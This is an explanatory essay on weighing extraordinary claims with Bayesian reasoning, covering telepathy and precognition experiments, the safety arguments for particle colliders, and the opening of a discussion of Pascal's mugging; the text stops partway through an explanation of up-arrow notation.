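Additional witnesses can overcome a tiny prior. Charles Babbage, the computing pioneer, argued in 1838 that enough independent witnesses could establish any miracle, provided that each tells the truth more often than not. Earman shows that a weaker condition is enough, namely that each witness is more likely to report the miracle if it happened than if it didn't.

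A very poor witness might have a 90% chance of reporting a miracle if it happened and a 60% chance if it did not. Each such report multiplies the odds of the miracle by only 1.5. Yet 69 such witnesses who all reported the miracle would raise its probability from one in a trillion to more than half.

This result depends heavily on independence, as the value of the dam's second sensor did. Earman notes that many Americans say aliens have abducted them, and adds that hundreds of millions of such reports would not persuade him. Because the witnesses' drawings and stories are similar, he suspects they have been watching the same television programmes. He would be more impressed by a piece of a flying saucer. His position is reasonable, but it relies on an assumption about how the reports arose, which investigators can check.

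### Mrs Stewart's card guessing

In *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his textbook on probability, the physicist E. T. Jaynes shows what happens when a single mistake could explain all of the evidence. Samuel Soal and Frederick Bateman reported in 1954 that Mrs Gloria Stewart guessed 9,410 of 37,100 cards correctly. With a one-in-five chance on each card, she would have averaged about 7,420 by luck alone, with a standard deviation of 77. Her score was 25.8 standard deviations above that average.

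The hypothesis that she could guess cards at the rate she achieved has a likelihood ratio of about 10<sup>136</sup> relative to pure chance, which is enough to overwhelm any ordinary prior against it. Jaynes agrees that if telepathy and chance were the only possibilities, anyone would have to accept telepathy.

Jaynes lists other possible explanations: mistakes in the records, a hidden mirror, leaving out Mrs Stewart's bad days, and fabrication. Together these make up the error hypothesis, that the evidence came from mistake, fraud, chance selection or faulty equipment. Any of them could produce 9,410 correct guesses about as easily as telepathy could.

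Suppose telepathy has a prior of 10<sup>−12</sup>, the error hypothesis has a prior of 10<sup>−4</sup>, and both predict the data equally well. The table shows what happens as the data become less probable under pure chance.

| How strongly the data count against chance | Telepathy | Error | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data yet | 10<sup>−12</sup> | 0.01% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 9 × 10<sup>−10</sup> | 9% | 91% |
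| 1,000,000 to 1 | 9.9 × 10<sup>−9</sup> | 99% | 1% |
| 10<sup>136</sup> to 1 | 10<sup>−8</sup> | almost 100% | practically 0 |

The probability of telepathy rises ten-thousandfold and then stops at about 10<sup>−8</sup>, the ratio of its prior to the prior for error. The data are equally likely under telepathy and error, so another million cards guessed under the same conditions would not change that ratio. Jaynes concludes that sensational reports defeat their own purpose, because the more improbable the scores are by luck, the more firmly a sceptical reader will believe that error produced them.

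Better controls can get past this ceiling. If a test were so tightly run that an error would produce a success only once in 1,000 times, while real telepathy would succeed almost every time, a success would multiply the odds of telepathy against error by about 1,000. Three such successes, with independent safeguards, would turn odds of 1 to 100 million into odds of about 10 to 1 in favour of telepathy. The hard part is keeping the safeguards independent, since one dishonest experimenter could defeat all three.

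Jaynes had himself been disbelieved at first when he and a student, Larry Bretthorst, found a way of analysing signals that improved resolution by orders of magnitude over the usual method. Other researchers would have accepted a 50% improvement more easily, because the hypothesis that the two were charlatans had a higher prior than an improvement as large as the one they claimed. They gave away their programs so that doubters could try the method on their own data, where a fraudulent method would have failed, and the method gained acceptance.

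The argument depends on the ratio of two priors, which people choose by judgement, so it doesn't show that telepathy is false. Jaynes put his own prior for extrasensory perception at about 10<sup>−10</sup>. A researcher who gave telepathy one chance in 1,000 and error one in 10,000 would, with correct arithmetic, be 91% sure of telepathy after the same experiment. The prior for error would be the questionable figure, because it is very low for a long experiment run by enthusiasts. Jaynes mentions that later evidence also pointed to deception in Soal's work.

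### Bem's nine experiments

In 2011 the social psychologist Daryl Bem published *Feeling the Future* in a leading psychology journal. It reported nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, and eight of the nine gave statistically significant evidence of precognition, the ability to sense future events. In the first experiment, 100 students saw two curtains on a screen and guessed which one hid a picture. The computer chose the side at random only after each guess. When the picture was erotic, the students guessed correctly in 828 of 1,560 trials (53.1%), compared with the 50% expected by chance.

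Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues replied in the same journal with *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data* (2011). They calculated a likelihood ratio for each of Bem's ten main tests. One test favoured precognition by more than 3 to 1, three favoured chance by more than 3 to 1, and the other six gave only weak evidence either way. They also suggested an illustrative prior for precognition of 10<sup>−20</sup>, which is so low that precognition would remain very unlikely even after strong results.

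Bem, Wesley Johnson and the statistician Jessica Utts objected to a different prior, the one over effect sizes. Precognition could be weak or strong, so a Bayesian has to spread probability over the possible effect sizes before calculating a likelihood ratio. Wagenmakers and colleagues had used a standard distribution that puts half of its probability on effects larger than one standard deviation, while Bem's average effect was about a fifth of one. With a distribution concentrated on small effects, Bem, Utts and Johnson got a combined likelihood ratio of 13,669 in favour of precognition.

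A simplified calculation for the first experiment shows how much this choice matters. The data are the same in every row.

| Success rate expected under precognition | Likelihood ratio, precognition against chance |
|---|---|
| Anything from 0% to 100%, all equally probable | 0.6 |
| Anything from 50% to 100% | 1.2 |
| Anything from 50% to 60% | 6 |
| Exactly 53.07% | 19 |

This is because, as in the lottery, a hypothesis that could have produced almost any score gains little support from the one that came up. The last row shows the strongest support these data can give any version of precognition, and only someone who had already seen the result would choose that version. Bem, Utts and Johnson had a good point, since nobody expects psychic powers strong enough that we would have noticed them long ago. But the dispute also shows that a single likelihood ratio for a vague hypothesis can be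 misleading.

Their figure still falls far short of making precognition probable. With the priors from the card-guessing example, a likelihood ratio of 13,669 would raise the probability of precognition to about six in a billion and the probability of error to 58%. A realistic prior for error would be much higher than one in 10,000. The sceptics proposed several possible sources of error: selective publication, loose methods and "questionable research practices", such as trying several analyses and reporting the one that worked. None of these requires fraud, and all were common in psychology.

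Many psychologists drew this conclusion and found it alarming. *Why Most Research Findings About Psi Are False* describes how Bem's use of his field's ordinary methods made people distrust them. If standard procedures could show that students see the future, they might have supported other false claims too. The controversy helped start a movement for more rigorous research practices.

### Closing off the errors

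The first replications removed some of the ways researchers could fool themselves. In *Failing the Future*, Ritchie, Wiseman and French (2012) made three attempts to replicate Bem's experiment on whether practising words *after* a memory test improves the score, and all three failed. They registered their plans in advance, so they could not choose an analysis to suit the results. With 150 participants in total, the combined *p*-value was 0.83, so chance alone would produce results at least as favourable to precognition 83% of the time.

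Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023) repeated the curtain experiment at laboratories in several countries as part of the Transparent Psi Project, reported in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*. According to the project's supplementary materials, believers in psychic phenomena and sceptics agreed on the design beforehand, including what would count as success.

The safeguards targeted each error on Jaynes's list. The software sent every result to a public archive, which made it hard to alter results or omit unfavorable ones. Outside auditors monitored the work, and tamper-evident seals protected the data and the program. The laboratories kept logs and documented their staff training. *The Transparent Psi Project (TPP)* reports a pilot with 184 participants, who guessed correctly 49.49% of the time. In *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental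 protocol*, Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues (2025) have since adopted the same procedures for another test of Bem's claim.

In the main study, more than 2,000 people made about 38,000 guesses about the location of erotic pictures and were right 49.89% of the time. If the true rate were the 53.07% that Bem found, a score this low would be about 10<sup>33</sup> times less probable than under pure chance. Even a true rate of 51% would make it 10,000 times less probable. However, a rate of 50.1% fits the result almost as well as chance does, so the study does not rule out an effect too small for anyone to have noticed in Bem's data.

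This evidence helps distinguish precognition from error, because a real effect should have survived the safeguards and one caused by errors should have disappeared. A believer can reply that precognition fades under close scrutiny, but that extra assumption lowers the prior and makes precognition behave exactly as an error would.

Bem had discussed his findings on American television, while The Skeptic's *The Transparent Psi Project* complains that the negative result attracted very little attention. This difference in coverage can mislead anyone who learns about science from the news. In *The Psi of Eros*, Wagenmakers asks whether similar procedures could test homeopathy or faith healing.

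### Extraordinary claims and extraordinary evidence

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized the slogan "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" in his 1980 television series *Cosmos*, but the idea is much older. Earman quotes Peter Annet, an eighteenth-century critic of Christianity: "A history of an extraordinary uncommon kind should have more than common proof." Earman calls this a platitude, since Hume's opponents accepted it too and believed they had the proof.

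The slogan is correct as a statement about likelihood ratios. A claim with a prior of one in a trillion needs a likelihood ratio of about a trillion to reach even odds. Some priors may be too small for any evidence a person could gather to overcome, and that possibility matters for the stranger's promise in Pascal's mugging. The evidence has to be extraordinarily improbable if the claim is false, but it doesn't have to look impressive. A clerk's note of a lottery number can meet this standard even though 37,100 card guesses can fall short of it.

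The slogan becomes an excuse for ignoring evidence when people apply it to each result separately. Twelve independent results with a likelihood ratio of 10 each have a combined likelihood ratio of a trillion. A sceptic who dismisses each one as "not extraordinary" will never change their mind, however many there are. Believers overcount the evidence when they multiply the likelihood ratios of results that share a source of error.

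If a sceptic also answers every successful experiment by imagining a subtler fraud, no result could ever count in favour of the claim. Both sides can prevent this by stating in advance which errors are plausible and which controls would exclude them, as they did in the Transparent Psi Project. A sceptic who still suspects an error afterwards should be able to say what it was and how to test for it.

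Sometimes people use the slogan to avoid looking at the evidence at all, a problem that also arises with cold fusion. Jaynes recalls that in Laplace's youth, educated people dismissed reports of meteorites as ignorant folklore. They knew some mechanics and thought it preposterous that stones could fall from the sky, and most of the witnesses were uneducated. In 1803, a fall at L'Aigle in Normandy left fragments for the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot and others to study, and Laplace changed his mind.

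## Particle colliders: when the safety argument may itself be wrong

In the card-guessing experiments, the main doubt was about the evidence. A calculated probability can also mislead if the calculation is wrong. If physicists conclude that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the Earth, the chance that they have made a mistake may be much larger than that.

The problem goes back to the 1940s, when physicists at Los Alamos asked whether a nuclear explosion could start an unstoppable chain reaction in the atmosphere. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded in a laboratory report that it was unreasonable to expect nitrogen fusion to spread through the air. They gave no numerical estimate of the risk, but acknowledged a "distant probability" that a reaction might spread in a more complicated way than they had assumed.

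*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) recounts a 1959 interview in which Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, reportedly said that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million. The calculated chance had supposedly come out slightly lower. Kent found nothing in the wartime analysis that could produce such a figure. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, told Kent through a colleague that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

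### Strangelets, vacuum decay and black holes

Similar fears later arose about two particle accelerators. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory, smashes gold nuclei together. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the European laboratory CERN, mostly collides protons, at much higher energies. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) traces the public controversy to July 1999, when *Scientific American* printed a letter from Walter Wagner, a reader who worried that RHIC might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but added that RHIC might produce strangelets.

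Strangelets are hypothetical lumps of matter that contain strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. A stable, negatively charged strangelet could attract nuclei and convert them into more strange matter until it had consumed the Earth. Most theorists expect any strangelet to fall apart within about a nanosecond, or to have a positive charge and repel nuclei.

The second fear was vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, and a violent enough collision might start a bubble of lower-energy vacuum that would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The third fear was that the LHC would make microscopic black holes, which is possible only if space has extra dimensions that make gravity much stronger at very short distances. Physicists expect such black holes to evaporate at once, but a stable one that got stuck inside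 the Earth might grow.

The main reply to all these fears is the cosmic-ray argument. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some hit the atmosphere with more energy than the LHC can produce. In CERN's official safety review, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that more than 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> cosmic rays of sufficient energy have struck the Earth since it formed. About 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> collisions in total were expected in the LHC's two largest detectors over their working lives. The Earth has therefore survived the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes, and the Sun, with its larger surface, about a billion.

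The Earth's survival under cosmic rays is not enough to show that strangelets or black holes made in a collider would be harmless. A cosmic ray that hits a stationary nucleus throws the products forward at nearly the speed of light, whereas two beams that meet head-on can leave them almost at rest. A fast strangelet might break up harmlessly, and a fast black hole might fly straight through the Earth, while slow ones might stay inside it. This difference in speed does not affect the argument about vacuum decay.

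### How the first safety studies misread their own figures

Two groups of physicists studied strangelets before RHIC started. Brookhaven's review team argued from the survival of the Moon, whose iron-rich surface has been exposed to cosmic rays for 4.5 billion years with no atmosphere to protect it. A group at CERN argued from the observed rate of supernovae. Strangelets made in space would eventually be swept up into new stars and blow them apart, so that rate limits how often strangelets can form. The CERN group concluded that RHIC's risk of destroying the Earth was below 2 × 10<sup>−9</sup> a year.

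Both groups initially misjudged what their figures meant. The CERN group wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But at a risk of 2 × 10<sup>−9</sup> a year, the expected number of catastrophes over that period is one, and the chance of at least one is about 63%. The Brookhaven team described an upper limit of roughly one in 10,000 on the risk from RHIC's ten-year run as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

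In a note added in 2015, Kent suggested how the Brookhaven team might have made this mistake. Let *q* be the expected number of dangerous strangelets produced at RHIC. On the team's more cautious assumptions, cosmic rays would have produced about 10,000 times as many on the Moon, so

$$P(\text{the Moon survives})=e^{-10{,}000\,q}$$

The Moon's survival would have been practically impossible if *q* were 1, but would still have had a 37% chance if *q* were one in 10,000. Its survival therefore rules out a near-certain catastrophe at RHIC but is only weak evidence against a one-in-10,000 risk. After Kent's criticism, the team withdrew its reassuring descriptions and recalculated its limits, which then ranged from 10<sup>−5</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>−11</sup> depending on the assumptions.

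### A formula for argument failure

Even a correctly interpreted figure depends on the argument that produced it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a standard rule of probability. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the claim that the argument is sound. Then

$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid \text{not-}A)\,P(\text{not-}A)$$

A safety report supplies only *P(X | A)*, the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion. Suppose also that the argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening. The total is

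$$10^{-9}\times 0.999+10^{-3}\times 10^{-3}\approx 10^{-6}$$

This is a thousand times the figure in the report, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the safety argument is wrong. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound | Chance that the argument is flawed | Probability of catastrophe if it is flawed | Overall probability |
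|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 10<sup>−20</sup> | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 90 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | about 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 10 |

The calculated probability in the second row is a hundred billion times smaller than in the first, but the overall risk is almost the same. Once a calculated risk is this low, making the argument more reliable reduces the overall risk far more than lowering the calculated risk further. In the last row, argument failure is irrelevant because the calculated risk is already high.

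To gauge how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received the scrutiny given to those in top journals. They also cite a study that found errors in about 11% of statistical results sampled from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. These figures are rough guides at best, because physics may have a lower error rate than medicine, many errors leave the conclusion intact, and many serious ones never lead to a retraction.

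Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into errors of calculation, model and theory. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory when he used the Earth's heat to estimate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew that radioactivity keeps the Earth's interior warm.

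"Probing the Improbable" uses Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in the Pacific on 1 March 1954, as an example of a model failure. The designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it was 15 because they had left out the reactions of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The designers were experts at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had calculated that the atmosphere would not ignite. They understood the underlying physics and knew how much was at stake.

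The CERN group's limit of 2 × 10<sup>−9</sup> a year for RHIC rests on about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − 0.9999<sup>30</sup>, or about 0.3%. To compare this with the limit, we have to multiply it by the probability of catastrophe if there is an error. The product exceeds 2 × 10<sup>−9</sup> if that probability is above about one in 1.5 million. Ord and colleagues leave out this multiplication when they say that the 0.3% would easily overshadow the risk estimate.

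Some of the steps were open to specific doubts. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, noted that a strangelet with a lifetime between a millionth of a second and a million years could destroy the Earth if made at RHIC, yet decay in space long before it reached a star. The argument from the Moon treated collisions between iron nuclei as a good substitute for collisions between gold nuclei. If only gold or similarly heavy nuclei can produce dangerous strangelets, the Moon's survival provides no useful limit on the risk. Kent argued more generally that nobody can establish a very small limit on a risk without being equally confident of every assumption behind it.

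### The evidence that survivors cannot use

RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found a different flaw in arguments from survival in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005). Nobody can observe the past destruction of their own planet. If vacuum decay wiped out a typical region of the universe every 10,000 years, very few planets would last for billions of years, but any observers would be living on one of those few. They would see the same long record of survival that we see. Because of this observer selection effect, the Earth's survival does little to distinguish a dangerous universe from a safe one.

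Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for observer selection bias by looking at objects whose destruction would have left us alive. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole or a ball of strange matter, and the galaxy contains many stars more than 10 billion years old. This evidence cannot limit the rate of vacuum decay, because a bubble expanding at the speed of light would kill us the moment we saw it, so they used the Earth's age instead.

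If catastrophes strike each region of space at random, once every *τ* years on average, a region lasts until time *t* after the Big Bang with probability *e*<sup>−*t*/*τ*</sup>. If *τ* is short, most observers should live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Tegmark and Bostrom used estimates of when habitable planets formed to conclude with 99.9% confidence that *τ* is more than 1.1 billion years. They then assumed, following the Brookhaven review, that such disasters occur naturally at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would cause them. This put the annual risk from accelerators below 10<sup>−12</sup>.

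Kent found problems with this correction too. His *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* points out that strangelets and asteroids can destroy a planet only after it has formed. A planet that formed late is therefore just as likely to survive its first 4.6 billion years as one that formed early, so the Earth's formation date is no evidence about the rate of such catastrophes. This objection is sound for most catastrophes but seems not to apply to vacuum decay, which would ruin a region of space before any planet formed there. Kent's other objection applies to every case. On the Brookhaven team's most conservative assumptions, the factor of 1,000 shrinks to 10, which would weaken the limit to 10<sup>−10</sup> a year.

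Ord and colleagues rightly treat this episode as a demonstrated failure of an argument in an important safety case. The flaw did not reveal any danger, however. Better evidence was available, and most of the reassurance remained.

### Stacking the arguments about black holes

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) describes how physicists repeatedly changed their reasons for thinking that black holes posed no danger. In 1999 they said that no foreseeable collider could make a black hole, but two teams showed in 2001 that the LHC might. CERN's 2003 safety report relied on Hawking radiation, the process by which black holes should evaporate. After a pioneer of that theory questioned it in 2004, CERN commissioned a new study.

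The result was *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), in which Giddings and Mangano assumed at each stage that the previous defence had failed and asked what would still protect the Earth.

Their first defence was that microscopic black holes should decay in about 10<sup>−27</sup> seconds. They relied on Hawking's theory and on the general principle of quantum mechanics that anything decays unless a conservation law prevents it. No such law would prevent a black hole made from ordinary particles from decaying.

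If black holes were stable after all, most would start with an electric charge, because the quarks that formed them were charged. Matter slows charged objects down, so the Earth would have stopped many of the charged black holes made by cosmic rays, and the Sun would have stopped the heavier ones. Both still exist, so this argument leaves open a danger only from stable black holes that lose their charge.

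Giddings and Mangano then calculated how fast a stable, neutral black hole could grow. This depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its stronger, extra-dimensional form to its ordinary one. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, growth inside the Earth would take longer than the solar system has left. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, white dwarfs could not have lasted as long as they have. These dead stars pack the mass of the Sun into a volume like the Earth's, so they are dense enough to stop even fast, neutral black holes. The two ranges overlap, so at least one argument applies whatever the distance is.

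| Dimensions of space and time | Shortest time for a black hole to grow large inside the Earth | What would have happened to dense stars |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | tens of thousands of years | White dwarfs destroyed quickly |
| 7 | 6 to 80 billion years | White dwarfs destroyed within about 80 million years |
| 8 or more | about 100 billion years | Neutron stars destroyed within about 10 million years |

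The figures are for the simplest versions of each theory. Astronomers know of white dwarfs more than a billion years old. Observer selection effects don't bias this evidence, because people on Earth would have survived the loss of a distant star.

If three independent arguments each had a one-in-100 chance of failing, the chance that all three failed would be one in a million. A one-in-10,000 chance of a shared mistake, like the faulty cable between the dam's two sensors, would raise that to at least one in 10,000. The arguments here could share a mistake, because the same two authors made them all and the ones about stars depend on the same cosmic-ray data.

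In one respect, though, the connection between the arguments makes them stronger. A black hole would be dangerous only if it did not emit Hawking radiation but still lost its charge, which would happen through a very similar quantum process. If physicists are wrong about Hawking radiation, they are probably wrong about this process too, in which case the black holes would keep their charge and the Earth and Sun would have stopped them.

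The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga argued that the study had not ruled out every danger. Johnson says that Giddings and Mangano answered some of Plaga's points but not others.

### How likely is disaster if the argument fails?

Ord and colleagues applied their formula to the LHC with an illustrative limit of 1,000 expected deaths. The world then had 6.5 billion people, so the probability of destroying it could be at most 1,000 divided by 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. If the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume such a low figure without a substantive argument and called for further analysis.

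Nobody knows *P(X | not-A)*, the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is unsound. Ord and colleagues agree, but reply that when a report gives a risk of one in a billion, almost any plausible value will raise the total probability of catastrophe. That is true, but the total may still be too small to matter. A mistake in a safety argument removes a reason for confidence without providing evidence of danger, so the probability of catastrophe returns to roughly what it was before anyone made the argument.

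For black holes, that probability may be very small. Suppose there is a one-in-100 chance that extra dimensions of the right kind exist, a one-in-10,000 chance that black holes are stable, and a one-in-100 chance that stable ones lose their charge. The product is 10<sup>−8</sup>. With a one-in-10,000 chance of a flaw in the safety argument, the expected number of deaths would be less than 0.01, and the LHC would easily pass the test.

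However, these low estimates rely on the same physics as the safety argument. An arithmetic error about white dwarfs would leave the estimates intact, but a deep error in quantum theory might not. The figure of 0.15% is therefore easy to defend if only the calculations are wrong, but harder if the theory is. Distinguishing these kinds of failure is more useful here than choosing a single value for *P(X | not-A)*.

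Critics also said that the method would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. The many-gods objection to Pascal's wager uses the same reasoning. The risks do not cancel out as neatly for a collider, because physicists can describe specific ways it might cause a disaster. But abandoning the experiment also carries a risk, since it might have led to a discovery that saved many lives.

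A third objection is that the method applies to itself, because the paper that proposes it might be wrong. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it is wrong and that the reported 10<sup>−9</sup> should stand. The overall probability is then

$$0.9\times 10^{-9}+0.1\times 10^{-6}\approx 10^{-7}$$

This is still about a hundred times the reported figure. Even a reader who thinks the method is probably mistaken should trust the original number much less.

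### What risk is acceptable?

Kent criticized the RHIC studies for treating small probabilities as safe without considering the stakes. The CERN group's upper limit on the probability of catastrophe over RHIC's planned ten years was 2 × 10<sup>−8</sup>. With six billion people at risk, that limit allows 120 expected deaths, and the Brookhaven team's weakest limit of 10<sup>−5</sup> allows 60,000. Kent argued that no government would approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. Multiplying the probability by the number of people is an ordinary calculation of expected value, though Alvaro de Rujula, who led the CERN group, called it "absurd".

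These figures are upper limits, as Kent stressed, and the true risk may be zero. He argued that a limit is not reassuring enough by itself if a risk that high would be unacceptable.

For comparison, Kent used British rules on nuclear waste, which aimed to keep the annual risk of serious harm to a small group below one in a million. If such an accident killed about five people, a catastrophe that killed everyone, about a billion times as many, should have an annual probability below 10<sup>−15</sup>. Counting the 10<sup>17</sup> people who might live over the next billion years would lower this limit to 10<sup>−22</sup>.

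Hardly any safety argument could meet this standard. An argument with a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed would meet it only if the probability of catastrophe given a flaw were below 10<sup>−11</sup>. Kent acknowledged the complaint that such rules might make progress impossible, and that a full assessment should include the benefits of research. Some physicists and officials preferred an "asteroid test", under which a risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, about 10<sup>−9</sup> a year. Kent replied that an industry could not excuse killing 10,000 people a year by pointing out that many more die of natural causes. Others would ignore such small probabilities altogether, but this creates other problems.

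### In court and in operation

Opponents tried to stop the LHC in several courts, but by late 2009 no court had ruled on whether it was safe. A Swiss court dismissed a case in 2008 because a treaty gives CERN immunity. A German suit failed and went to appeal, and the European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency request by email without giving reasons. In Hawaii, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued the US government, which had helped fund the LHC. Judge Helen Gillmor wrote that the debate "is of concern to more than just the physicists", but she dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction.

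Johnson, a law professor, argues that judges who cannot check the physics should examine how the experts reached their conclusion. CERN's 2008 review had five authors, four of whom worked in CERN's own theory division. CERN's chief scientific officer said in 2007 that staff had instructions to describe the probability of disaster as zero rather than very small, which breaks Cromwell's rule. A conflict of interest is a reason to raise the estimated chance that the safety argument is flawed, though it does not make a collider dangerous. Kent recommends appointing a second team to look for flaws in the safety case, as do Ord and colleagues.

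In August 2008, John Ellis of CERN told colleagues that the way to end the argument was to get the LHC working. Johnson objects that a slow-growing black hole would give no sign of itself for a long time. If the growth took tens of thousands of years, the first decades would be uneventful whether or not the Earth was doomed, so they are almost no evidence about whether this danger is real.

Nobody would survive a sudden catastrophe to record it, so the observer selection effect again weakens the evidence from uneventful years, even though they seem to count for more against this kind of catastrophe. Even without that effect, by the rule of thumb for events that have never happened, ten years without a disaster would support only the conclusion that the annual risk is below about 30%.

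The colliders' measurements are much better evidence, because they test the assumptions behind the safety arguments. Ellis and colleagues report that RHIC later collided copper nuclei, which are close in size to iron, and that the same model described the particles from copper and gold collisions. This supports using iron as a substitute for gold, one of the assumptions Kent had questioned. The particles' speeds were also consistent with the Brookhaven team's assumptions. In the model, each collision has a temperature of about 1.6 trillion degrees, at which a strangelet is extremely unlikely to form.

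These results apply to strangelets, and a more powerful collider would need a new analysis of black holes. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) did this analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's design energy and ruled out the production of stable charged black holes.

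## Pascal's mugging: a stranger's promise of an astronomical reward

In Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for a little money and claims that something enormous, though finite, is at stake. The stranger offers only this claim, whereas people who feared particle colliders could at least describe how a strangelet or a black hole might destroy the Earth.

### Yudkowsky's mugger and Bostrom's

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and rationality, posed the problem in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars, threatening to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if the victim refuses. This number, written in a notation for very large numbers, is vastly larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10<sup>80</sup>). Almost everyone would refuse, but even if the chance that the stranger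 is telling the truth is only one in 10<sup>1000</sup>, the expected number of deaths from refusing is astronomical.

Yudkowsky worried about an AI that would do this calculation literally. A person can dismiss the stranger, but a program has only the common sense its code provides. He wrote that he would rather question his own grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars, but he couldn't say which part of the reasoning was wrong.

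The version best known to philosophers is *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a short dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun offers to repay the contents of Pascal's wallet many times over. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at one in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the amount. Pascal answers that such a large repayment is much less likely than a small one.

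The mugger then claims to have magic powers and asks how likely he is to keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion (10<sup>−16</sup>). After hearing this estimate, the mugger names the reward, which is 1,000 quadrillion (10<sup>18</sup>) extra days of happy life. The expected gain is 100 happy days and the wallet is worth only one, so Pascal hands it over.

The mugger wins because he gets Pascal to state a probability before naming the reward. Pascal could have repeated his earlier answer that the more the mugger promises, the less he believes him. If Pascal's probability fell as fast as the reward grew, raising the offer would not help the mugger. Kosonen notes that the mugger can always find a high enough offer if the victim assigns a fixed nonzero probability to the mugger delivering any finite amount he promises.

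In a 2013 follow-up, *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky complained that 10<sup>18</sup> days is far too small a reward to show the problem, because he was willing to put the chance that a random person has such powers below one in 10<sup>18</sup>. His own puzzle was about rewards so large that the standard way of assigning priors cannot make the probability small enough to offset them. He also regretted that people had begun to use "Pascal's mugging" for any charitable appeal with high stakes, since high stakes alone do not make a probability low.

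### How a short description can name a huge number

The standard method Yudkowsky had in mind is a complexity prior, which halves a hypothesis's prior probability for every extra bit needed to describe it. A hypothesis that takes 20 more bits to describe than another starts out 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, times less probable. Evidence can easily overcome such a penalty, as it did when Mark Xu gave his name.

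Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, turns this idea into an idealized method of prediction. It takes every computer program that could have produced the observations so far, gives each a weight that halves with every additional bit of length, and predicts by combining their outputs using these weights. Nobody can carry it out in full, because no general procedure can tell which programs will eventually produce an output.

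The relevant length is the program's, and the length of an English sentence can be a poor guide to it. "Thor throws the lightning" is shorter than a statement of the laws of electromagnetism, but a program that simulated Thor's mind would be much longer than one that applied those laws. The mugger's story also needs a long program, because it has to specify another universe, its inhabitants and their interest in five dollars.

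If the story takes 1,000 bits to describe, its prior is about 10<sup>−301</sup>, which is small enough to make the expected value of an offer to save a googol (10<sup>100</sup>) lives negligible. For an offer to save a googolplex lives (10 to the power of a googol), the story would need to be more than a googol bits long to have the same effect, but a very short program can calculate a googolplex.

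Up-arrow notation shows how cheaply numbers can grow. One arrow means exponentiation, two arrows mean repeated exponentiation, and each further arrow repeats the operation before it:

- 2↑4 = 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16
- 2↑↑4 = 2↑(2↑(2↑2)) = 2↑16 = 65,536
- 2↑↑5 = 2↑65,536, a number with almost 20,000 digits

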